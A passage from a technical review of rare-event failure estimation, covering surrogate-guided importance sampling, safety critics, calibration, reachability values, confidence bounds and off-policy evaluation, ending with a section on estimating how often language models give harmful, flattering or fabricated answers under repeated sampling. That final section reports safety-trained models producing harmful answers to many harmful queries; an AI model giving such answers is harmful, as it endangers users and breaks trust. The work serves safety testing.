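Newer methods also use a learned model to save expensive simulations while they train the proposal. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) uses a neural network to predict how close each input comes to failure, and runs the real simulator only on selected inputs near the predicted failure boundary. The paper reports accuracy similar to adaptive sampling with the real simulator on problems with up to 100 dimensions, using substantially fewer simulations. If the tester then draws new samples from the final proposal and runs the real simulator on them, errors in the network can't bias the estimate. However, the method selects inputs only from the current proposal's samples, so it is unlikely to correct the network in a failure region that the proposal has already left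 out.

Renganathan and Booth's *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a Gaussian process in a similar role and adds samples from the nominal distribution. They write that their method won't miss any failure region, but their proof requires unlimited simulations and assumes that the Gaussian process converges to the truth. Their two-dimensional tests use 500 adaptive simulations, of which between 8 and 150 come from the nominal distribution by their formula. Even 150 nominal samples would have only about a 0.15% chance of hitting a separate failure region with probability 10⁻⁵.

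On a test function with a failure probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, the paper's preferred estimate settled close to the true value after about 200 simulations. This estimate adds a weighted correction from the real simulations to the failure probability according to the Gaussian process. But by the paper's formulas, the Gaussian process passes exactly through every point it was trained on, so the correction is zero at those points, which make up all or nearly all of the simulations. The estimate is then essentially the failure probability according to the Gaussian process alone, and the guarantee for exact weights no longer covers it. The version that used only weighted real simulations consistently underestimated the failure probability.

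## Can a learned risk value be read as a failure probability?

Many safety systems use a network's output as the measure of risk, without importance weights to correct its errors. For example, a robot may reject any action with a predicted chance of failure above 1%, or a drone may return to base when its score drops below zero.

### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a network that predicts the chance of future failure from a state and an action. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues train one in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), using only a signal that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside their deliberate pessimism for now, the update is the familiar one:

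Q(s, a) ← c + γ Q(s′, π),

where c is 1 if the step ends in failure, in which case the second term is 0. With a table and enough visits to every entry, Q converges. With a network, it can diverge or settle on a wrong value, as in any bootstrapped evaluation.

Even a perfectly trained critic's output equals the failure probability only if γ is 1. In the earlier system, where each step in B has a crash probability of 10⁻⁵ and the run stays in B with probability 0.99, the true crash probability is 10⁻³. With γ = 0.99, the exact discounted value is 10⁻⁵/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5 × 10⁻⁴. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result about the probability of safely reaching a base set. Discounting does not change which states have a nonzero value, but it gives earlier arrivals a higher value.

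### Errors too small for the loss to notice

Suppose the true failure probability from a state is 10⁻⁵. A critic that predicts zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁰. If it trains on the outcomes of complete runs, the randomness of those outcomes contributes about 10⁻⁵ to the average squared loss. Predicting zero instead of the true probability therefore raises the loss by one part in 100,000, which an engineer could not see in the training curve.

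The *logarithmic loss*, or cross-entropy, is the usual alternative. For a prediction q and a target y between 0 and 1, it is

−y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q).

*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that predicting the mean of the targets minimises the expected loss, so the learned value can still be read as a probability. The table gives the average extra loss from a wrong prediction when the true probability is 10⁻⁵.

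| Prediction | Extra squared loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | infinite |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Squared loss penalizes a prediction of zero as much as a prediction of twice the true value. Under logarithmic loss, an estimate ten times too low has a loss about 11% higher than the true value would. Logarithmic loss only helps if the data contain failures, because both losses push the estimate toward zero when no recorded run from a state fails.

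The best theoretical evidence for the logarithmic loss concerns learning a policy. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use it in fitted Q-iteration, the version of fitted Q-evaluation that searches for the best policy. With n records, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is of order

√(v* · C · N / n) + C · N / n,

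leaving out factors of 1/(1 − γ), logarithms and a term that vanishes with more rounds. Here v* is the expected cost of the best policy, C measures coverage and N the size of the function class. The usual bound for squared loss lacks the factor v*, so the new one is much smaller when the best policy almost never fails. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that squared loss can't adapt to small costs in this way, and *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss* (2025) proves the corresponding advantage of logarithmic loss for ordinary regression.

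If a bound of this form also held for evaluating a policy with failure probability μ, it would reduce the data needed for a given relative error by a factor of about 1/μ. However, Ayoub and colleagues assume Bellman completeness and data that cover every state any policy could reach. They also point out that the two losses give identical answers with a table, so the benefit depends on how a restricted function class trades off errors between states.

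That trade-off can still go badly wrong. In the earlier example where the approximator gives 2u for A and u for B, fitted Q-evaluation with equal weights reported a crash probability of about 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³. For small probabilities, logarithmic loss makes the two estimates in this model add up to the sum of their targets, so

3u′ = 1.99u + 10⁻⁵.

The reported crash probability settles at about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still one-fiftieth of the true value. In the system that never fails, with estimates w and 2w, the same rule gives 3w′ = 3.98w, so the estimates grow by 33% per round, compared with 19% under squared loss.

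### Learning the logarithm of the risk

Chemists face the same problem of scale when they estimate the *committor*, the probability that a molecule reaches one stable shape before returning to another. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) analyses a loss that Mitchell and Rotskoff proposed in 2024, the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and its Bellman target. An estimate ten times too low then gives the same loss whether the true probability is 0.1 or 10⁻⁵. The paper proves that the true committor is the only function at which no small change alters the loss to first order. But the proof allows changes of any shape, which a network with limited parameters can't make. It also uses the exact average over next states inside the logarithm.

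The logarithm introduces a bias when next states are simulated. Suppose a state leads to failure with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a state with a risk of 10⁻⁶, so its true risk is about 0.01. If the evaluator takes the logarithm of the risk at each sampled next state and then averages the logarithms, the result corresponds to a risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 9,000 times too low. Averaging the risk over many simulations from each state before taking the logarithm reduces the bias. *Approximating committor functions* (2026) describes a loss of this kind and cites another work's numerical tests, in which losses with a logarithm gave better results than losses without one.

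*Inexact iterative numerical linear algebra for neural network-based spectral estimation* (2023) instead passes the network's output through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and uses a matching softplus loss. If every simulation runs to its end, this amounts to logistic regression on the outcomes.

Another remedy is to rebalance the data by keeping every failed run but only a share s of the safe ones, which multiplies the odds of failure by 1/s. With s = 10⁻⁴, a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ becomes about 0.09, which a network can learn easily. Multiplying the predicted odds by s recovers the original scale, and a 20% error in the odds remains a 20% error. This correction is valid when the network learns from the outcomes of complete runs. With bootstrapping, discarding safe steps changes the transition probabilities, so each target needs its own weight.

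### Calibration

A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, since a critic that gives every state the system's average failure rate meets it.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues study predictors of whether a robot will complete its task in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026). They score the prediction at each moment by its squared difference from the final outcome, and prove that the value function minimises this score. On simulated and real robot data, predictors trained by bootstrapping scored better than those trained directly on final outcomes with cross-entropy. This is good evidence that bootstrapping can produce useful probabilities, but the robots failed often. The paper cites success rates of 30% to 60% for such systems on unfamiliar tasks. If failures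 had a probability of 10⁻⁵, a predictor that always gave success a probability of 1 would have a calibration error of only 10⁻⁵, despite missing every failure.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) reports similar results for three simulated systems controlled from camera images. Recalibration consistently reduced the predictors' overconfidence, and statistical bounds on the calibration error held at least as often as intended. The errors are measured in hundredths, which is too coarse for rare failures.

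When outcomes are not available, an evaluator can calibrate against Bellman targets. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), van der Laan and Kallus sort states into groups by predicted value and replace each group's prediction with its average target, repeating until the predictions settle. The guarantee on the remaining calibration error does not require completeness or realizability, because the method only learns a function of one number, the predicted value.

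Bellman calibration would correct the estimate of 10⁻⁵ in the fitted Q-evaluation example. The faulty estimates for A and B differ, so each state forms its own group, and with enough data the repeated averaging converges to 10⁻³ for both, the same value a table would give. But calibration can't separate states to which the network has given the same score. If one state in a thousand has a risk of 1% and the others have none, but the network scores them all the same, calibration assigns 10⁻⁵ to all of them. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore call Bellman calibration a minimal requirement, not a guarantee of accuracy.

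### Conservative critics

For safety, an estimate that is reliably too high may be good enough. The critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues is designed to overestimate risk. During training, it raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the predicted risk of actions in the data. With a table, each round gives

Q(s, a) = target + α · [ π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1 ],

where π is the current policy, β the policy that produced the data, and α the strength of the adjustment. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the term in brackets is never negative, so the average estimate is too high.

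The theorem comes from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which uses the opposite sign to underestimate rewards. With a finite dataset, α must also be large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The theorem covers only the average over the policy's actions, but the robot checks the risk of each action separately. Suppose the data contain two actions in proportions of 90% and 10%, the policy chooses them equally often, and each has a true risk of 10⁻⁵. In a one-step problem with α = 0.001, the critic's risk estimates are about −0.0004 for the first action and 0.004 for the second. Their average is about 180 times the true risk, but the first action's risk is underestimated. If the data come from the policy itself, the brackets are zero and there is no safety margin.

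Kumar and colleagues do prove a bound for every action in the recorded states, using a simpler adjustment that never lowers the predicted risk. Both theorems assume that the function class can represent each round's result exactly. Their extension to linear models bounds only an average over the recorded states, and it requires α to be large enough to cancel the projection error, which depends on the exact Bellman targets. Their extension to neural networks also relies on an approximation for very wide networks and assumes one small gradient step per round. Neither extension gives an engineer a way to check whether α is large enough for an ordinary network.

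Bharadhwaj and colleagues also bound the failure probability after each policy update. One term in the bound is

√(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits how much the policy may change and ε_C is the largest change in predicted risk, over all states, from switching to the new policy for one step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is 1,400 times ε_C. Unless ε_C is tiny or the critic's overestimate is large enough to offset the term, the bound is above 1 and rules out nothing.

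In their simulations of navigating, pushing and walking robots, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, the robots failed fairly often early in training, which the researchers attribute mainly to the critic's approximation error. The experiments show that the critic makes training safer, but not that its output is an upper bound on risk.

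### Distributions of returns

When failures differ in severity, an evaluator may want to know how bad the worst runs are. *Conditional value at risk* at level α is the average cost of the worst share α of runs. Suppose that out of 1,000 drone deliveries, 990 cause no damage, nine cause $100 of damage each and one causes $10,000. The mean damage is $10.90, but the conditional value at risk is $1,090 at the 1% level and $10,000 at the 0.1% level. If every failure has cost 1 and every other run has cost 0, the conditional value at risk is p/α for any failure probability p below α, so it gives no information beyond p.

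Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of total cost from each state. The Bellman step takes the distribution at each possible next state, multiplies its values by γ, adds the immediate cost and mixes the results. A *categorical* method stores the probability of each value on a fixed grid. When a value falls between two grid points, the method splits its probability between them. Rowland and colleagues proved in 2018 that the tabular version converges. If the grid contains only 0 and 1, the method is an ordinary safety critic, and the usual cross-entropy training minimises the logarithmic loss.

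A *quantile* method instead stores a fixed number of values, each representing an equal share of runs. Dabney and colleagues proved that its tabular version also converges, but the limit can be useless for rare failures. Consider a state from which each step crashes with probability 0.2%, ends the run safely with probability 0.8% and otherwise returns to the same state, so that one run in five crashes. With 200 stored values, the highest represents the 99.75th percentile. If all 200 are zero, the Bellman update gives a cost of 1 with probability only 0.2%, so the 99.75th percentile is still zero and all the values stay at zero. For any γ below 1 the limit is unique, so the method converges to an estimate of zero risk from any starting values.

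Hong and colleagues give conditions for a sound distributional version of fitted Q-evaluation. The Bellman step must shrink some measure of distance between distributions. Only the correct Bellman update may minimize the training loss, and a small loss must imply a small distance.

The Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another, meets the first condition but fails as a training loss. Suppose a state leads to failure with probability p and to safety otherwise. The average distance between an estimate q of p and the sampled outcomes is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For any p below one half, q = 0 minimises this average, so training would set the estimated probability of every rare failure to zero. Losses such as the squared Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence avoid this bias.

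With such losses, Hong and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein error shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N records. The tabular theorem covers every state, but its bound is divided by the share of the data that the rarest state-action pair receives. If that share is 0.1% and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 10⁻⁵ would take about 10²⁰ records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorems for larger problems bound only the average error over the states the target policy visits. All of these theorems assume completeness, and those for larger problems also limit the complexity of the function class. A tail measure magnifies the error, since a Wasserstein error of e allows an error of up to e/α in conditional value at risk.

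Their methods were more accurate than earlier ones on most of the seven Atari games tested, with up to 10,000 records. However, the methods did not rank in the order the theory predicted. They suggest this is because the completeness assumption fails and network training finds poor local minima. They measured accuracy by Wasserstein error, which is a poor measure of accuracy on the rarest outcomes.

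### Reachability values

*Reachability analysis* determines whether a controller can avoid failure at all. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, which is zero or negative once failure has occurred. The reachability value V(x) is the smallest distance along the rest of the run under the best possible control. If V(x) ≤ 0, failure is unavoidable. For a given controller and next state x′, V(x) = min{ l(x), V(x′) }.

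This update is not a contraction. If a car is parked 5 metres from a wall, the equation reads V = min{5, V}, which holds for every V up to 5. A table that starts at −1 would therefore call the parked car doomed forever. Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 with a discounted version, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives with the signs reversed:

V(x) = (1 − γ) · l(x) + γ · min{ l(x), V(x′) }.

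The discounted equation has a single solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for discounting when an adversary controls the disturbances.

At any fixed γ, discounting can change whether a state is classified as safe. Suppose a car with failed brakes moves one metre closer to a wall at each step. Let l be its distance from the wall in metres until impact, when l becomes −1 and stays there. The true value is −1 at every distance. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is −0.17 at three metres but +0.25 at four, so the method labels the car safe at four metres even though it is certain to crash. With γ = 0.99, the same mistake begins at 14 metres. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted update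 designed to preserve the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and its numerical results agree closely with conventional solutions.

The earlier convergence argument still works for a fixed controller, a linear approximator and data in which states appear as often as the system visits them, because taking the minimum with a fixed number never increases the difference between two estimates. The argument does not extend to ordinary neural networks. Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach (2021) trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time version of the reachability equation at points throughout the state space, instead of using sampled targets. It can handle more state variables than grid methods, which become impractical beyond about five, but a small equation error at the training points does not guarantee the correct boundary.

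Even an exact reachability value is a distance, not a probability. A half-metre margin might mean negligible risk in still air and high risk in gusty wind. *EigenSafe* (2025) criticises reachability values and similar scores for this reason and proposes a critic tied to the probability of staying safe.

### Checking a learned set on fresh runs

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, obtain a probability without trusting the network's values. They use the network only to propose a safe set S, such as all states with a predicted value above some threshold. They then draw N new states independently from S, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the k runs that fail. If ε satisfies

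Σ_{i=0}^{k} (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β,

then, with probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of S is unsafe. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true share were ε. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly trained, and does not depend on the number of state variables.

They derive this result twice, once from *scenario optimisation*, which bounds how often a solution chosen from random samples will fail on new ones, and once from *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on held-out data to bound the error on new cases. They also prove that split conformal prediction, the commonly used version, reduces to the scenario method, so applying both would add no evidence.

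In a test with three cars that had to avoid one another, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision, so at least 99.979% of the proposed set was safe, at 90% confidence. Tolerating some failures enlarged the set. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, a set with no observed failures covered 56% of the state space at a safety level of 99.999%, and lowering the level to 99.974% raised the coverage to 81%. Retraining the network on simulated outcomes enlarged the sets further. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network gave no usable set at 99.99% safety, but the retrained one gave a set covering 19% of the space.

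The guarantee depends on how the evaluator samples the states. Unsafe states are likely to cluster near the edge of S. If all of them lie in 1% of the set and the system always starts there, its failure rate is a hundred times the certified share. The evaluator must also fix S before drawing the samples, or allow for the number of sets tried. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, trying a million candidate sets raises the chance of a false guarantee only to 10⁻¹⁰. The simulator must match the real system. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. With random disturbances, the same calculation bounds the failure probability of a run that starts from a randomly drawn state in S, but not the risk from any particular state.

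This check needs as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. Even if no run fails, certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million runs at 95% confidence and about 37 million at β = 10⁻¹⁶. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a more efficient check by the company's researchers. They aim some runs at the predicted edge of the safe set and correct for this with importance weights. In tests on adaptive cruise control and a quadrotor, this gave tighter upper bounds than plain simulation. The candidate safe sets came from simplified physical models, but the check would work the same way for a set proposed by a network.

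## When can the estimate be given a valid confidence bound?

Plain simulation gives a valid bound without any assumption about a network. If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. Showing that the probability is at most 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free runs. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that a limit of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if one run fails and 6.3/n if two do.

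Importance sampling can support the same claim with far fewer runs, but only if the tester knows how large the weights of failing runs can be.

### The price of a large weight

Let Z be a run's weight if the run fails and 0 otherwise, so that Z averages μ. Maurer and Pontil published the *empirical Bernstein bound* in 2009 for values between 0 and 1, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* extends it to weighted runs. If Z can't exceed W, then with probability at least 1 − β,

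μ ≤ Z̄ + √( 2 V̂ ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 W ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) ),

where Z̄ and V̂ are the mean and variance of Z in N runs. The last term, the range term, allows for heavy failures that the sample may have missed. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6 W/N.

If the tester wants to claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵ and weights can be as large as 10, the range term alone requires about 8.6 million runs, far more than plain simulation needs. If the tester knows that no failing run can have a weight above 0.001, the term requires only about 860 runs.

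The same data can therefore give very different upper limits, depending on what the tester knows about failures that did not occur in the sample. Suppose half of 2,000 runs fail, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, which gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The upper limit is 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ if the ceiling is 0.001, but about 0.04 if the ceiling is 10.

This saving requires a ceiling that applies only to the weights of failing runs. Weights average exactly 1 over all runs, so at least one run must weigh 1 or more, and a ceiling on all runs can't be below 1.

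This limits the certification method that DNV describes, which comes from the same paper as the weighted bound. The method uses defensive importance sampling, so the ceiling on its weights is 1 divided by the share of nominal runs. Since that ceiling is always above 1, claiming a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵ requires at least 860,000 runs, nearly three times as many as plain simulation needs when it produces no failures.

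The method can still do better than plain simulation when the true failure rate is close to the claimed limit. Plain simulation then records many failures, and the random variation in their number matters more than the range term. Both of the paper's tests are of this kind, so neither shows an advantage for rare failures. For a quadrotor with a true failure rate of about 0.0137, a million runs gave an upper limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain simulation. In the other test, a car with adaptive cruise control had a failure rate of 0.00845, and the gap between the bound and this figure shrank roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N.

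A valid bound requires some outside knowledge about unseen weights. *PACK** (2026), which applies importance sampling to protein design, caps each weight at a threshold and estimates from the sample how often weights exceed it. The method also requires an assumed limit on the average excess, which the researchers set to 20 before drawing the final batch.

### Learning a set that contains every failure

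In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) obtain this knowledge by assuming that if some combination of disturbances causes a failure, so does any combination at least as extreme in every coordinate. Under this assumption, one safe run proves that every combination no more extreme in any coordinate is also safe.

The method simulates a first batch with any rare-event technique and collects the boxes from its safe runs. It trains a neural network to separate failures from safe runs, then adjusts the network's threshold until everything classified as safe lies inside the boxes, which an integer-programming solver checks. The remaining set must therefore contain every failure, including kinds that never occurred in the first batch.

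The solver next finds the *dominating points* of this set, which are the most probable points in its separate parts. The second-stage proposal is a mixture with one component for each dominating point. The method samples from this mixture to estimate the probability of the whole learned set. That probability can't be smaller than the failure probability, because the set contains every failure even if the network is badly trained. Bad training makes the set too large and the estimate too high.

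The proof in the appendix to the published version of *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* also gives a ceiling on the weights. For independent standard normal disturbances and m equally weighted components, no run in the learned set can weigh more than

W = m · e^(−r²/2),

where r is the distance from the origin to the nearest dominating point. Take the earlier system with one normal disturbance, which fails above 4 or below −4.5. Two components, centred on 4 and −4.5, give a ceiling of 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.00067. With 10,000 runs, the Bernstein bound would typically give an upper limit of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ for a true probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation would need roughly nine million runs for a limit that tight. If the proposal had only the component at 4, a failure at −4.5 would weigh about 2 × 10¹¹ and more extreme ones even more, so there would be no ceiling.

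The main theorem of Arief and colleagues limits how fast the required number of runs grows as failures become rarer. It does not itself give an upper limit for a particular test, but an evaluator can get one by putting the ceiling into the Bernstein bound. The ceiling also holds if the evaluator runs the real simulator in the second stage and counts only real failures, which removes the deliberate overestimate.

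In a two-dimensional test with failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴, the method's upper and lower estimates always enclosed the true value. Without the network, the boxes gave an upper estimate up to a hundred times looser. For a random walk, the upper estimates were up to 2.5 times the true probability. In an appendix test, the sum of six random quantities exceeds a threshold with probability 1.23 × 10⁻⁵. The new method overestimated this probability by 44%, while the cross-entropy method underestimated it by 66% and multilevel splitting by 48%.

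The most realistic test has no known answer. An automated car follows a human driver whose throttle changes at random 15 times in a minute, and plain simulation produced no crash in 10,000 runs. To support their assumption, Arief and colleagues plot safe and crashing cases for pairs of the first five disturbances, with the others held constant. The plots are consistent with the assumption, but they can't rule out exceptions elsewhere in the 15 dimensions. For example, an emergency brake that responds only when the car ahead decelerates hard could prevent a crash in that case but allow one when the deceleration is milder. The boxes might then contain real failures, which would make the upper limit invalid.

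Formal proof can replace the assumption for some software. Ray and Thakkar divide a program's inputs into regions and use an automated solver to prove that the program behaves correctly throughout some of them. The tester then needs to sample only the unproved regions. If their total probability is w, 3w/τ failure-free runs are enough to claim a failure rate of τ. For example, if τ is 10⁻⁹ and w is 0.001, the tester needs three million runs instead of three billion.

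In one of Ray and Thakkar's experiments, their method needed about 520 runs to decide whether a program met its reliability target, even when the true rate was very close to it. Plain simulation could not decide the closest cases in 200,000 runs. But their tool handles only deterministic programs with integer inputs and fairly simple arithmetic, and they could evaluate 126 of the 601 programs in a standard collection. A neural controller in a physical simulator is well beyond what the tool can handle.

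Other recent guarantees also depend on information about the failure set. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) bounds the error using the number of dimensions, the distance to the failure boundary and the boundary's local shape. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees that hold even when the weights have infinite variance, but they require a limit on how badly the proposal covers the target distribution.

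### Why the sample gives no warning

Testers often judge a proposal by the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted runs that would carry the same information:

(Σ Zᵢ)² / Σ Zᵢ².

In the earlier car test that missed the steering crashes, about 5,000 braking crashes all had the same weight, so the effective sample size was about 5,000, the highest value possible for that many crashes. A single steering crash would have reduced the effective sample size to about 1. It therefore drops only after the missing kind of failure has appeared, when the jump in the estimate has already exposed the problem. The sample variance has the same defect because it is calculated from the same values.

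Checking that the weights of all runs average 1 does not help either. Steering crashes have a nominal probability of 10⁻⁵, so missing them lowers the expected average by only 10⁻⁵, far too little to notice.

Arief and colleagues prove that when a proposal distribution covers only one of two failure regions, a moderately sized sample can be very likely to give a small relative variance even though the true relative variance grows exponentially as failures become rarer. In their two-dimensional test, a cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian proposal gave estimates about 50% too low, yet its reported relative error was under 5% in most cases.

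*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that an estimate from too few samples is very probably well below the true probability. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact sample size at which the estimate becomes consistent, meaning it approaches the true probability. That size depends on the weights of all failures, so a tester who has missed a kind of failure can't calculate it from the sample.

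### Fixing the proposal and the number of runs

The Bernstein bound assumes that the tester chose N in advance and drew every run independently from the same proposal. Stopping when the result looks good breaks the first condition, even in plain simulation.

Suppose a tester wants to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ and checks for failures after 300,000 runs. If any have occurred, the tester continues to 474,000 runs, where the usual 95% limit allows one failure, and if necessary to 630,000 and 775,000 runs, where it allows two and three. Each check on its own has about a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system with a true rate of 10⁻⁵, but the chance that at least one of the four does so is about 11%.

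A *confidence sequence* solves this problem by giving an interval for each number of runs, with the stated probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The tester can then stop at any time. Ray and Thakkar estimate that using a confidence sequence increases the number of runs by only a small factor. They also note that empirical Bernstein versions exist for importance sampling, provided the weights have a known upper limit. These versions can allow the tester to retrain the proposal during the count, as long as the limit holds for every proposal used.

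It is simpler to freeze the proposal, leave out the training runs and draw a fresh batch of a size chosen beforehand. A tester who retrains and tests again after a disappointing result has to account for every attempt. Keeping an overall confidence of 95% across ten attempts means using β = 0.005 for each, which raises the number of runs the range term requires by 62%.

### Bounds from logged data

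With logged data, the evaluator can't choose a better proposal but can calculate a ceiling on the weights from the two policies. Thomas and colleagues used this ceiling in 2015 for *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) explains that their method applies concentration inequalities to importance-weighted outcomes to get a lower confidence limit on the target policy's average reward. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses a version based on the Maurer-Pontil inequality to deploy new policies safely in one-step decision problems.

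The ceiling on the weight depends strongly on the horizon. In the one-state problem with 20 steps, where a weight can exceed a million, the evaluator would need about 900 million trajectories to reduce the range term to 0.01. If no action is more than 1.05 times as likely under the target policy as under the logging policy, the ceiling over the same 20 steps is 2.65. A log of about 2.3 million trajectories without a failure would then support a claim that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵.

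Capping large weights can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the probability of finishing safely remains valid. But the bound can be too low to be useful. In the one-state problem, a cap of 100 reduces the expected estimate for a perfectly safe policy from 1 to about 0.0001.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead. These rely on the sample variance, so they give false confidence when the log contains no heavily weighted failures.

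Value functions can also provide an interval. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) considers every function in a chosen class that satisfies the Bellman equation closely enough on the data, and reports the highest and lowest policy values among them. A wide interval can reveal some kinds of missing data. In the earlier example where the records contain only steps from state X, every crash probability fits the data, so the interval would run from 0 to 1. However, the guarantee assumes realizability.

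Conformal methods avoid that assumption by using errors on held-out runs to set the width of the interval. When the target and logging policies differ, these methods weight the held-out runs to account for the difference. A poor network makes the intervals wide but doesn't invalidate them. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the approach to problems with many steps and stresses that conformal guarantees hold for finite samples and any distribution.

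Those guarantees usually concern the outcome of one new run. If 4% of patients suffer a complication, a 95% prediction that the next patient will not is valid, but it is little help to a hospital that wants to know the complication rate. Even if the two policies were identical, a prediction of "no failure" at a level of 99.999% would take about 100,000 failure-free held-out runs. That is fewer than the 300,000 for plain simulation because the standard conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the held-out samples the evaluator might have drawn, rather than with 95% confidence for the one actually drawn.

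The finite-sample guarantee also weakens when the evaluator must estimate the weights. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) proves coverage only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) uses a similar limit argument for estimated weights. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) extends the approach to runs without a fixed end. Its off-policy guarantee is also asymptotic and includes a term for the error in the estimated weights. The method uses blocks of several steps, and longer blocks make the weights harder to estimate.

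## Do the guarantees hold for rare outputs of language models?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, which makes generation a sequential decision problem. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon is the length of the answer. A run fails if the finished answer is harmful. The value V(s) of a partial answer s is the probability that the finished answer will be harmful if the model continues from s.

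The tabular theorems do not apply to language models, even roughly. Each text can be reached only by adding its last token to the text before it, so the states form a tree whose branches never rejoin. The proofs assume that every state recurs indefinitely, but most partial answers longer than a few words will occur at most once in any test.

Importance sampling works better because the only randomness is in the choice of tokens, and the model computes the probability of every choice. The weight of a complete answer is therefore exact and the estimate is unbiased, although it can still miss whole kinds of failure. The tester needs access to the token probabilities and must compute them under the settings users will get. For example, discarding unlikely tokens before sampling changes the probabilities.

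### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful queries to five models with safety training. They first took each model's greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to every query. Another language model, trained for this task, classified each answer as harmful or not.

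| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B answered only five queries harmfully under greedy decoding, but repeated sampling produced harmful answers to about 230. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer queries harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when each query was sampled a few times, but more when each was sampled over 1,000 times.

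To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers sampled from a variant of each model that was more likely to give harmful answers, and weighted every answer by the exact ratio of its probabilities under the two models. With 1,000 samples per query, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, on 20 harmless queries for each.

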